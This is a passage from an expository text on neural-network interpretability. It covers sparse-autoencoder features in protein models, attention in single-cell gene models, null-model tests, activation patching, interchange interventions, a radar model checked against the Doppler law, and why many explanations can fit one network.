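There are many more features than neurons, but training penalises the total strength of the features as well as errors in reconstructing $x$, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning, whereas individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Training doesn't assign these meanings, so researchers have to work them out afterwards.

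In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied this method to a small version of ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and ESM-2 treats each amino acid much as other language models treat a word. Simon and Zou turned the 320 neurons in each of its six layers into about 10,000 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins with labels for parts such as binding sites.

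They scored each feature as a detector for each concept. *Precision* $P$ is the share of the amino acids marked by the feature that belong to the concept, and *recall* $R$ is the share of the concept that the feature finds. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

One feature marks two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but it marks only 1.1% of the amino acids in these regions, which would give it an F1 of 0.02. Simon and Zou instead count a whole region as found if the feature marks any part of it, so this feature scores 1. That is sensible for a detector, but a feature with a perfect score may still represent only a small part of the concept.

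A feature or neuron matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts, including binding sites and structural motifs, while the neurons covered 15. Most features remained unexplained, since fewer than 20% of them across the layers could be labelled with Swiss-Prot concepts.

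Comparing 10,000 features with 433 concepts means testing more than four million pairs, so some could match by chance. Simon and Zou therefore repeated the analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. None of the shuffled model's features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the matches with binding sites and motifs depended on training. Hundreds of its features did match individual types of amino acid, because the input already specifies the amino acid at each position and a network needs no training to represent it.

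Even when a feature matches "binding site", we still don't know how the model recognises one. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein language models mainly store patterns of amino acids that evolved together, rather than learning the physics of proteins. A feature could therefore respond to a familiar sequence without representing anything about why a molecule binds there.

A feature's label may also fit new data poorly. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA, and its developers found a feature associated with prophages, which are viral genes inserted into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested this feature on new genomes. In some genomes it was active only on prophages, but in others it gave a noisy signal or responded to unrelated DNA. On a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1, its average score was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier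 built on Evo 2.

### Gene regulation in single-cell models

Results for models of single cells have been less encouraging. Geneformer and scGPT learned from measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells. Two genes can vary together because one controls the other or because a third gene controls both. Some researchers have nevertheless treated the models' attention patterns as maps of gene regulation, inferring from strong attention between two genes that one controls the other.

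*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) checked this against experiments in which biologists turned down one gene at a time and measured which others changed. For 280 such experiments on leukaemia cells, ranking the other genes by Geneformer's attention identified the genes that changed with an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for ranking them by ordinary correlation with the targeted gene.

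Kendiukhov did better than both with a much simpler method, ranking genes by how much their activity varies from cell to cell, which gave an AUC of 0.881. This ranking ignores which gene the biologists turned down, so it contains no information about which gene regulates which. It presumably works because some genes react to almost any disturbance. A model that combined three such statistics about each gene reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by only 0.0004.

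In retinal cells, attention did beat correlation, with an AUC of 0.748 against 0.658. This is weak evidence that attention represents regulation, because the simple statistics reached 0.942 on the same cells, and adding attention improved that by only 0.0001. Kendiukhov concludes that attention was just a better stand-in for those statistics than correlation was.

Attention patterns in Geneformer's later layers matched a database of known regulatory relationships, with an AUC of up to 0.75. To test whether this mattered, Kendiukhov disabled the 50 attention heads (out of 324) that matched the database best. The AUC for the gene experiments barely changed, from 0.704 to 0.701, while disabling 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. This comparison may be less informative than it seems, because the starting value of 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13. If the other two scores also come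 from layer 13, disabling heads in the layers after it could not have affected them, and the late layers matched the database best.

Kendiukhov also acknowledges having no positive control, a case where regulation is known to be present and the tests find it. The negative results could therefore be partly due to weak tests. The tests also covered only attention and a few other components, so information about regulation could be elsewhere in the model.

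Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested the outputs of such models instead. They compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple rules. One task was to predict gene activity after biologists had turned up two genes, A and B, at once. The simplest useful rule adds the two separate effects:

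$$\hat y = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

If a gene's activity (on a logarithmic scale) is normally 5, but 6 with A turned up and 7 with B turned up, the rule adds the two increases and predicts 8 with both turned up. All seven deep-learning models had larger errors than this rule on the 62 test pairs. They were also no better than a rule that always predicted no change at finding genes whose response to a pair differed from the sum of the separate changes.

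In a second task, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that no training experiment had changed. None of them consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average result of the training experiments. The most accurate method was a linear model first trained on gene-changing experiments in other cells. Training first on undisturbed cells helped only slightly, as we would expect if such data mostly show which genes vary together.

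Later work is divided on these predictions. *Systema*, a framework for evaluating them, also found that across ten datasets, simple averages did about as well as three established methods. But the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some measures in several newer benchmarks, and describes the question as open.

### Features in random language models

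Simon and Zou's shuffled copy of ESM-2 is a *null model*, a network known to lack the mechanism in question. Adebayo and colleagues used randomised networks in a similar way to check heat maps.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on Pythia, a family of language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights, then scored the features with a common automatic method. In this method, a separate language model reads passages where a feature is active and describes the feature. It then uses the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activate the feature. The description scores well if these judgements are right.

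For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model. Scores were near chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each word's input with fresh random numbers every time the word appeared. Features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few words, which makes them easy to describe. A random network can produce such features because it still receives the same numbers each time a word appears. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the automatic score did not measure this difference.

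The problem is worse in some cases than in others. The gap between trained and random networks was larger for the smallest Pythia models, and Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which trained networks yielded much better features than random ones. The scoring method matters too. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scored features by whether their effects on the model's output could be explained. In later layers, features from trained autoencoders had more explainable effects, while random features did not. But these random features came from an untrained autoencoder attached to a trained language model, so we can't infer how features of a random language model would score.

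### Dead salmons and the test against null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods of studying networks produce such false findings. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of 5%, about 50 out of 1,000 unrelated measurements will appear significant by chance.

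The paper reproduces this with an untrained version of BERT, a language model, using random weights. The researchers averaged its activations over each of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, then looked for correlations between the main patterns of variation in each layer and whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations passed the 5% significance threshold, though the researchers expect a standard correction for multiple tests to remove them.

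A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance, and this result is harder to dismiss as luck. Random weights still turn different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that the activations for "awful" tend to go with negative reviews, even if BERT has learned nothing about sentiment.

The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
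|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on arbitrary choices | Correlations without a correction for the number of tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | A linear probe for a quantity stored in a nonlinear form |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits that both reproduce the behaviour |
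| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researchers measure one thing and report another | Claiming that a network computes a quantity because a probe can read it |

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deepest problem because more precise measurements don't remove it.

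To guard against dead salmons, the paper proposes a statistical test. Researchers choose a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network. They then repeat the whole analysis on $B$ null models and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models with } T_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B + 1}$$

If 7 out of 100 random networks score at least as well as the trained one, $p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08. If none do, $p$ is about 0.01. With only 20 random networks, $p$ is still below 0.05 if none of them score as well as the trained one.

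Testing a probe on a random network can reveal whether the probe computes the carry itself by adding the two digits. Unlike a control task, which changes the labels, this test changes the network. If the random network also preserves the digits, such a probe will predict the carry as accurately from it as from the trained network.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none were statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks. These probes are therefore not good evidence that BERT has learned anything about sentiment, though it may have. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on random networks, because much of the information is already available from the words.

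The third task was to read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia's activations for their names. The null models kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each word at the input, and had random weights only in the layers above. Probes on the embeddings already had an $R^2$ of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, so training had given the layers some role in representing location. If the null models had also used random embeddings, the comparison could not have separated the layers' contribution from the embeddings' contribution.

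The paper also suggests other null models, such as partly trained networks, and says researchers should report which they used. It calls passing such a test a low bar. The models trained only on past-tense sentences didn't need tense for their task, but they might well pass a test for it against fully random networks, because their initial values contained information about tense.

### From a mechanism in the model to a claim about the world

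Hu and colleagues argue that even if a quantity passes all these checks, and further experiments show that the model computes with it, this is still a discovery about the model. A model can predict its data well using quantities or steps other than those that produced the data, so a mechanism inside it is only a hypothesis about the world. They consider such hypotheses useful because a precise mechanism leads to precise predictions. But the evidence for those predictions has to come from outside the analysis of the model, such as from new data, experiments or measurements in the field.

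Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) reach a similar view in *From Observation to Insight*, which reviews the protein and single-cell studies and the network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law. They conclude that interpretability research is about "the model, not the world". But they go further than Hu and colleagues, arguing that researchers can't simply extract explanations after training and must design models to learn reusable mechanisms. The protein results fit this argument less well, since ordinary training did produce features that match biologists' categories.

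In the single-cell studies, attention was used to suggest which genes might regulate others, but experiments that turned genes down gave little support for reading it that way. In protein models, Simon and Zou found features active on parts of proteins where Swiss-Prot had no matching label, and proposed that some of these labels were missing from the database. A biochemist could test a proposed binding site by measuring whether the protein binds a molecule there.

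## Intervening on the model to test whether it follows the intended steps

A probe can show that a network's activations contain a carried digit or a speed, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers change the activations while the network is running and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were following the intended steps.

### Activation patching

In *activation patching*, a researcher copies activations from one run of a network into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's activations with the saved ones. If the model becomes more likely to answer "Paris", that component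 carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every component shows where in the network the information matters.

The choice of the second prompt determines what the researcher can find. The two prompts above differ only in the landmark, so the swap doesn't disturb components that only detect an English sentence about a location. Swapping in activations from an Italian translation would instead show where the model stores the language of the text. Setting a component's activations to zero disturbs all of this information at once. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites another objection, that replacing activations with either zeros or average values can put a network in a state that no real input would produce.

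If patching a component changes the answer, the component matters, but we may still not know what it computes. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state which operation they think the component performs, then predict which later quantities should change, and how, and which should stay the same. When the intended solution is a step-by-step procedure, we can read these predictions from the procedure.

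### Swapping an intermediate result

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the intended procedure first computes $S = a + b$ and then returns $S + c$. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses *interchange interventions* to test whether a network follows a procedure like this. These interventions make the same swap in the network and in the procedure.

We run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations that supposedly hold $S$, the sum of the first two numbers, which should be 9. We then run it on (1, 2, 3) and replace the corresponding activations with the saved ones. In the intended procedure, replacing $S$ with 9 and keeping $c = 3$ gives 12. If the network also returns 12, instead of its usual 6, it has used the inserted activations as $S$.

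One swap is not enough, and this one cannot distinguish the three hypotheses because all three numbers go up by 3. If the activations held $b + c$, we would insert 11, and adding $a = 1$ would also give 12. If they held $a + c$, we would insert 10, and adding $b = 2$ would give 12 again. With activations saved from (4, 7, 9) instead, the predicted output is 14 for $a + b$, 17 for $b + c$ and 15 for $a + c$.

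Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the *interchange-intervention accuracy*:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps on which the network and the procedure give the same output}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that this measure equals ordinary accuracy if both runs always use the same input, because such a swap changes nothing. The procedure is a *causal abstraction* of the network if the two agree on every possible swap, including swaps of several intermediate results at once.

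A network can give only correct answers and still fail this test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network with two true-or-false inputs that is right on all four combinations. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate results, and each can be swapped for any of the 16 ordered pairs of these combinations, giving 32 swaps. The network and the algorithm disagreed on six of them, so the network's accuracy on the swaps was 81.25%.

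For a small enough task, researchers can test every possible swap of activations between inputs. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that receives two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The intended procedure checks each pair separately, then checks whether the two results are the same. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. There are 6,561 ways to combine an input with a source input that supplies the swapped activations, and 531,441 ways to combine it with two source inputs, one for each intermediate result. The network's output matched the procedure's in every case.

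Nobody can test every swap in a large network, so *PLOT* (2026) defines the accuracy over only the evaluated pairs of inputs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a perfect causal abstraction as unlikely in networks trained on complex tasks, so it treats agreement as a matter of degree. Its method also allows for quantities spread over many neurons. It searches for directions in the activations that hold the quantity, then swaps only the part of the activations along those directions.

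A high accuracy can be misleading if few of the swaps distinguish the intended procedure from other procedures. The fast adder described earlier computes the same carries as the school method, but it computes each one directly from the digits. Suppose we swap the carry from the units column between pairs of sums of random numbers from 0 to 999. In the school method, changing this carry affects the hundreds column only if the tens digits add up to 9, which happens in 10% of sums. The two carries differ in 49.5% of pairs. The fast adder therefore disagrees with the school method on only about 5% of swaps, and its accuracy is about 95% even though it follows different steps. If we counted only the swaps that change the carry in sums whose tens digits add up to 9, its accuracy would be zero.

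### How a language model adds months

To work out which month is six months after August, we could count six places around a circle of twelve months, or we could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. The language model Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, which suggests that it uses the first method.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it uses the second. They first looked for directions in the activations that held the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer, then tested them by swapping values between prompts. For example, they inserted the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" and expected the answer "December". Just before one processing step in the model's 18th layer, swaps like this one worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for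 swaps of the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swaps of the answer worked almost every time. The model therefore combines the two inputs at that step.

To find out how the model combines the two numbers, the researchers copied activations between month questions and ordinary sums. If the model had added 6 and 8, inserting activations from the August question into an unrelated sum should make it output 14. In more than 60% of these experiments, it output the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never output a month. It also gave different numbers for questions with the same answer, such as 3 and 15 for two questions whose answer is March. When the researchers instead copied activations from "6 + 8 =" into month questions, the model answered "February".

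This also helps explain the model's mistakes. When adding twelve months or fewer, the model was right 82% of the time, and most of its errors were on questions where the answer falls in the following year. Even for questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, inserting the activations from those questions into an ordinary sum gave the correct total (here 30) in 63% of experiments. The model had often added correctly but then failed to convert the total into a month.

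### Testing whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient

Researchers often claim that a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components, produces some behaviour. The circuit is *sufficient* if it can produce the behaviour without relying on changes elsewhere in the network, and *necessary* if the behaviour fails when the circuit can't contribute.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain why sufficiency and necessity don't imply each other. If either of two components can trigger an output alone, like the two corner marks in the X-ray example, each is sufficient but neither looks necessary. If the output requires both, each is necessary but not sufficient.

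The first situation occurs in real networks, where "backup" heads may take over part of the work of an important attention head after researchers disable it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing immediately, but finches with permanent damage to the same region recover. Disabling a component therefore measures both what the component does and how the rest of the system reacts.

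Sufficiency tests differ in how they treat the components outside the proposed circuit. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a protein language model predicts the start of a protein, set all of those components to zero and checked whether the behaviour remained. A less disruptive test keeps their activations from the original input and gives only the circuit its activations from a changed input.

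Researchers build many circuits from experiments on one component at a time, which can miss interactions between components. Suppose component A feeds into component B. Patching A makes B recompute its output from the new value, while patching B leaves A at its original value. Neither experiment shows what B would contribute if A changed but B's output stayed the same.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much patching one component at a time can miss. They considered idealised networks with linear connections, and hypotheses in which the output is a polynomial of degree three or less in the components' values. Patching one component at a time leaves 30% of the dimensions of this set of hypotheses untested when there are two components, and 71% when there are five.

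The remedy is to patch both components together. Kadu and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, an early language model, for a well-known circuit that completes sentences such as "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the median run, changing an earlier attention head altered a later head's effect by only 2.6% of that effect's typical size, so in this case the effect measured one head at a time still held when both were patched. Kadu and colleagues still describe the result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

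### Testing a radar model against the Doppler law

Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, applied these methods to a physical law. They studied a transformer with 3.2 million parameters that predicts what a radar will record as a person walks around a room. When a radar wave bounces off something that is moving towards or away from the radar, its frequency shifts by

$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

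where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $v$ is the *radial velocity*, the speed along the line between the object and the radar. This radar operates at 5.8 gigahertz, so its wavelength is about 5.2 centimetres, and a radial velocity of 1 metre per second shifts the frequency by about 39 hertz.

The network receives the positions of 53 reflective markers on the person's body over 256 successive frames. It returns a spectrum, which gives the strength of the echo at each frequency. Neither $v$ nor $f$ appears in the training data, so the network would have to work out velocities from positions. Its first part processes the markers within each frame, and its second part compares frames.

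*What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026), a companion study of the outputs alone, shows why ordinary error is a poor guide here. It compares a related network with a version that has no attention between frames. Without that attention, the average error rose only from 4.82 to 4.95 decibels, but the correlation between the network's average frequencies and those expected from the law fell from 0.93 to 0.30.

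To compare the network with the law, Chen and colleagues had to translate both the inputs and the outputs into physical quantities. For the inputs, they computed each marker's distance $r$ from the radar and estimated its radial velocity from the frames before and after:

$$v_t \approx \frac{r_{t+1} - r_{t-1}}{2\,\Delta t}$$

They reduced each predicted spectrum to its *centroid*, the average frequency weighted by power. If a quarter of the power is at 20 hertz and the rest is at 40, the centroid is 35 hertz. They calculated the law's prediction by applying the formula to each marker and averaging the results, with more weight on larger parts of the body because these tend to reflect more of the wave. This test is close to the earlier condition for agreement between a model and its domain, but it compares only final outputs.

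### Scaling the velocity

Under the Doppler law, multiplying every radial velocity by $\alpha$ multiplies every frequency shift by $\alpha$. To test whether the model follows this law, Chen and colleagues split each marker's movement between frames into a part along the line to the radar and a sideways part. They multiplied the first part by $\alpha$, left the second unchanged, and rebuilt the person's path from the new movements. A factor of 0.5 halves the radial velocity, and a factor of −1 reverses it.

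For each factor, they ran the network on the original and altered movements and measured how much the centroids had scaled. If $z_i$ is the centroid for the original movement in time window $i$, and $z_i^{(\alpha)}$ is the centroid for the altered movement, the network's scaling is

$$m_f(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_i z_i\, z_i^{(\alpha)}}{\sum_i z_i^2}$$

Suppose the original centroids are 20, 40 and −10 hertz, and the network returns 11, 19 and −6 when the radial velocities are halved. Then $m_f(0.5) = 1040/2100$, or about 0.495, close to the 0.5 that the law requires. The researchers calculated the law's own scaling, $m_g(\alpha)$, in the same way, and combined the results for all the factors into one score:

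$$M = 1 - \frac{\sum_\alpha \big(m_f(\alpha) - m_g(\alpha)\big)^2}{\sum_\alpha \big(m_g(\alpha) - \bar m_g\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar m_g$ is the average of the law's scalings. A perfect score is 1, and the network scored 0.988.

This is strong evidence that the network's frequencies are proportional to radial velocity, but it doesn't test the constant $2/\lambda$. If every centroid were twice as high as it should be, $m_f$ and the score would be the same. In the companion study, a simple network with no special structure for time or the body got a fairly good score of 0.654 on a similar test, although its centroids had almost no correlation (0.01) with the expected ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that this network was nearly linear, so that scaling its input scaled its output regardless of the physics.

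### The circuit that responds to velocity

Each of the network's two parts has eight attention heads and one block of neurons, which gave the researchers 18 components to patch. To find a circuit, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the score when only the circuit received activations from the altered movement, then removed any new components that proved unnecessary. Afterwards, they checked whether the circuit was necessary by giving the altered activations to everything except the circuit.

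As a control, they repeated both tests with activations from unrelated time windows. The table shows how far each test lowered the original score of 0.988:

| Circuit | Only the circuit gets altered activations | Same test, unrelated windows | Only the rest gets altered activations | Same test, unrelated windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 components | 0.49 | 1.82 | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| 5 components | 0.24 | 2.39 | 3.08 | 2.17 |
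| 9 components | 0.09 | 3.05 | 3.50 | 3.23 |

The circuit of nine components keeps 91% of the score, and seven of the nine are in the part of the network that compares frames. The smallest circuit has three components, all from that part. One of its two attention heads focuses on the earliest frames in the window and the other on the latest, as we might expect if the network computes velocity by comparing positions at different times.

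Some losses are greater than 1 because the score can be negative. For example, if the network's output didn't change at all with velocity, $m_f$ would always be 1, and the score would be −2.45 with the companion study's factors of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. When the nine-component circuit kept its original activations, the score was −2.51, so without the circuit the network hardly responded to changes in velocity.

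The control strongly supports the claim that the circuit is sufficient. Activations from the matching window preserved almost all of the score, while those from unrelated windows destroyed it. The control for necessity is less informative because the losses were similar (3.50 and 3.23). The circuit kept its original activations both times, so we would expect a poor score whatever the other components received.

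The search also does not guarantee that this is the smallest circuit, or the only one that would pass the test.

### Where velocity appears in the network

The researchers also trained linear probes to predict each marker's radial velocity from the activations. Probes on activations from before the network compares frames had an $R^2$ of 0.019. Probes on single attention heads in the circuit reached at most 0.213, but a probe on all the circuit's heads together reached 0.761.

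The low value at the start is expected, because the network has processed each frame separately up to that point, and a single frame shows a marker's position but not its velocity. The high value afterwards does not prove that the network computes velocity. If one head holds an early position and another holds a late one, a linear probe on both can subtract them itself, just as a probe can add two digits to find a carry. The nine components outside the circuit also gave an $R^2$ of 0.347, even though the network barely responded to velocity when only those components received the altered movement. The patching experiments are therefore better evidence that the network uses velocity.

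Further patching gave some indication of how the circuit works. An attention head's pattern determines how much it takes from each frame, and its values are the information it takes. Replacing only the patterns in the circuit's heads with those from the altered movement lowered the score by 0.35, while replacing only the values lowered it by 1.31. Most of the response to velocity therefore depends on which frames the heads select. If the heads always compared the same two frames, their patterns wouldn't change and the response would have to come from the values.

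Chen and colleagues suggest that the network adapts the time gap to the speed, using short gaps for fast movements and longer ones for slow movements. This would be a sensible way to estimate velocity, but their own formula uses a fixed gap. They did not test the idea directly, for example by forcing the heads to use a particular gap.

### Sideways movement and higher speeds

The law also predicts that movement at right angles to the line of sight produces almost no Doppler shift, so the researchers removed all radial movement and scaled only the sideways part. The network's response was small, as predicted. The circuit and the remaining components also responded little, so this result supports the network's agreement with the law but does not help to identify the circuit.

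Finally, the researchers tested the range of scaling factors over which the agreement holds. The radar can measure radial velocities up to 2.6 metres per second, and the highest in the training data, averaged over the body, was 2.24, so the maximum scaling factor is about 1.16. The network followed the law closely between −1.16 and 1.16. The circuit also followed it closely for factors from 0 to 1, but for negative factors, which reverse the direction, it departed from the law sooner than the full network did. Components outside the circuit may therefore help the network to represent direction.

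Reversal was also difficult for this network design in the companion study, where the predicted frequency changed sign correctly in only about 70% of frames. The score in the later study could still be high because sign errors in frames with small frequency shifts have little effect on $m_f$.

Beyond a factor of about 1.16 in either direction, both the network and the circuit stopped following the law. The law still holds at these speeds, but the radar can't measure them properly and the network wasn't trained on them, and Chen and colleagues can't tell which caused the failure. Within the range where the network succeeded, the test may not have gone far beyond the speeds in its training data. If the people in the test recordings walked about as fast as those in the training data, only factors between 1 and 1.16 in size would have produced higher speeds.

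The study covers one linear law and one small network, and the companion study describes the data as coming from a single participant. The researchers reduced each spectrum to its centroid, which ignores how widely the frequencies spread and the finer patterns that moving arms and legs produce. Every test scaled the whole body's movement by the same factor, so it is unknown whether the network would follow the law if, say, only the arms moved faster.

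## Why several conflicting explanations can pass the same test

The search that found the nine-component circuit in the radar network did not establish whether a different circuit would have passed the same tests. An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only candidate that passes the tests. The term comes from statistics. In the epidemic model described earlier, the transmission rate and the infectious period are not identifiable from early case counts, however precise the counts are.

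Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether mechanistic explanations have the same problem. They used networks small enough for a computer to search almost all the possible explanations.

### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute XOR ("exclusive or"). XOR is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". A mechanistic explanation has to specify which gates the network uses and which neurons compute them.

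Some researchers first look for a circuit, then work out what its parts compute. Others first choose an algorithm, then search the network for activations that behave like the algorithm's intermediate results. Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies.

The circuit-first strategy began by running every possible sub-network on its own, with everything else deleted. Of these, 85 still computed XOR perfectly. The next step was to list, for each of the 85 circuits, every way of reading its neurons as logic gates in which each neuron's reading follows from the readings of the neurons that feed into it. There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

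To see how one circuit can have several readings, consider a simpler network with two hidden neurons, $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\ a + b - 0.5)$, and the output $3h_1 - 4h_2$:

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If we count $h_1$ as "on" above 0.5 and $h_2$ as "on" above 1, then $h_1$ computes "or", $h_2$ computes "and", and the output is "or, but not and". But if we move the cut-offs to 1.5 for $h_1$ and 0.25 for $h_2$, then $h_1$ computes "and" and $h_2$ computes "or". Both readings give the right answer for every input, but they disagree about which neuron computes "or" and which computes "and".

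Swapping activations between runs can settle this case. Suppose we run the network on (1, 0), but replace $h_1$ with 2, its value on (1, 1). The output is $3 \times 2 - 4 \times 0.5 = 4$, which counts as a 1. If $h_1$ computes "or", the swap changes nothing and the answer should stay at 1. If $h_1$ computes "and", the swap turns it on and the answer should become 0. The answer stays at 1, so $h_1$ does not compute "and".

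The algorithm-first strategy, which relies on such swaps, returned fewer explanations, but still far more than one. Méloux and colleagues tested two of the 56 XOR algorithms their search produced for a network of this depth. Both had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways to match their intermediate results to the network's activations.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations *incompatible* if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, a rough summary and a detailed account don't conflict. The definition is arguably too strict about location, though. If one layer computes "or" and the next passes it on unchanged, an explanation that points to either layer is right. Explanations that propose different algorithms conflict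 more seriously.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had fewer spare neurons.

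They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### Matching almost any network to almost any algorithm

Researchers use an *alignment map* to swap a quantity that is spread over many neurons. The map is an invertible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. Researchers swap one of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. The map is usually a rotation, which is linear.

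Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes uninformative if the map can be any invertible function. Every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts could.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
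- For every layer and every possible output, some setting of that layer's activations produces that output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each intermediate result of the algorithm its own neuron, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

A network could add by looking up sums in a stored table, without computing any carries. Its activations determine which two numbers it received, so a complicated enough map can calculate the carry from them and give it a separate coordinate. If we change that coordinate, the inverse map can return activations that make the network output whatever the school method would give with the changed carry. Such activations exist by the third assumption, and because the inputs are countable, their activations leave plenty of unused values for the map to use. The network therefore passes the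 test even though the map computes the carry and the network doesn't. This is also why the translation $t$ in the earlier condition for agreement with the domain had to be simple.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using the name-completion task that Kadu and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate result, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB (as in "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to") or ABBA. They trained an invertible neural network as the alignment map, and the interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% on Pythia language models with random weights, at every size they tested from 31 million to 410 million parameters. This happened even though random models can't do the task and so don't meet the fifth assumption.

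The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than a general way of reading the order from the activations.

Linear maps were more informative. Their accuracy on the largest model rose during training, roughly as the model learned the task. But it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may compute part of the solution itself.

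### How linear maps can mislead

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already described one way linear maps can fail. For a small example based on the same principle, suppose a network answers "yes" when $2v + w$ is positive. In normal runs, $w$ is 1 if some feature is present and −1 if it is absent, while $v$ is always 0. A third neuron, $u$, takes the same values as $w$, but no later step uses it.

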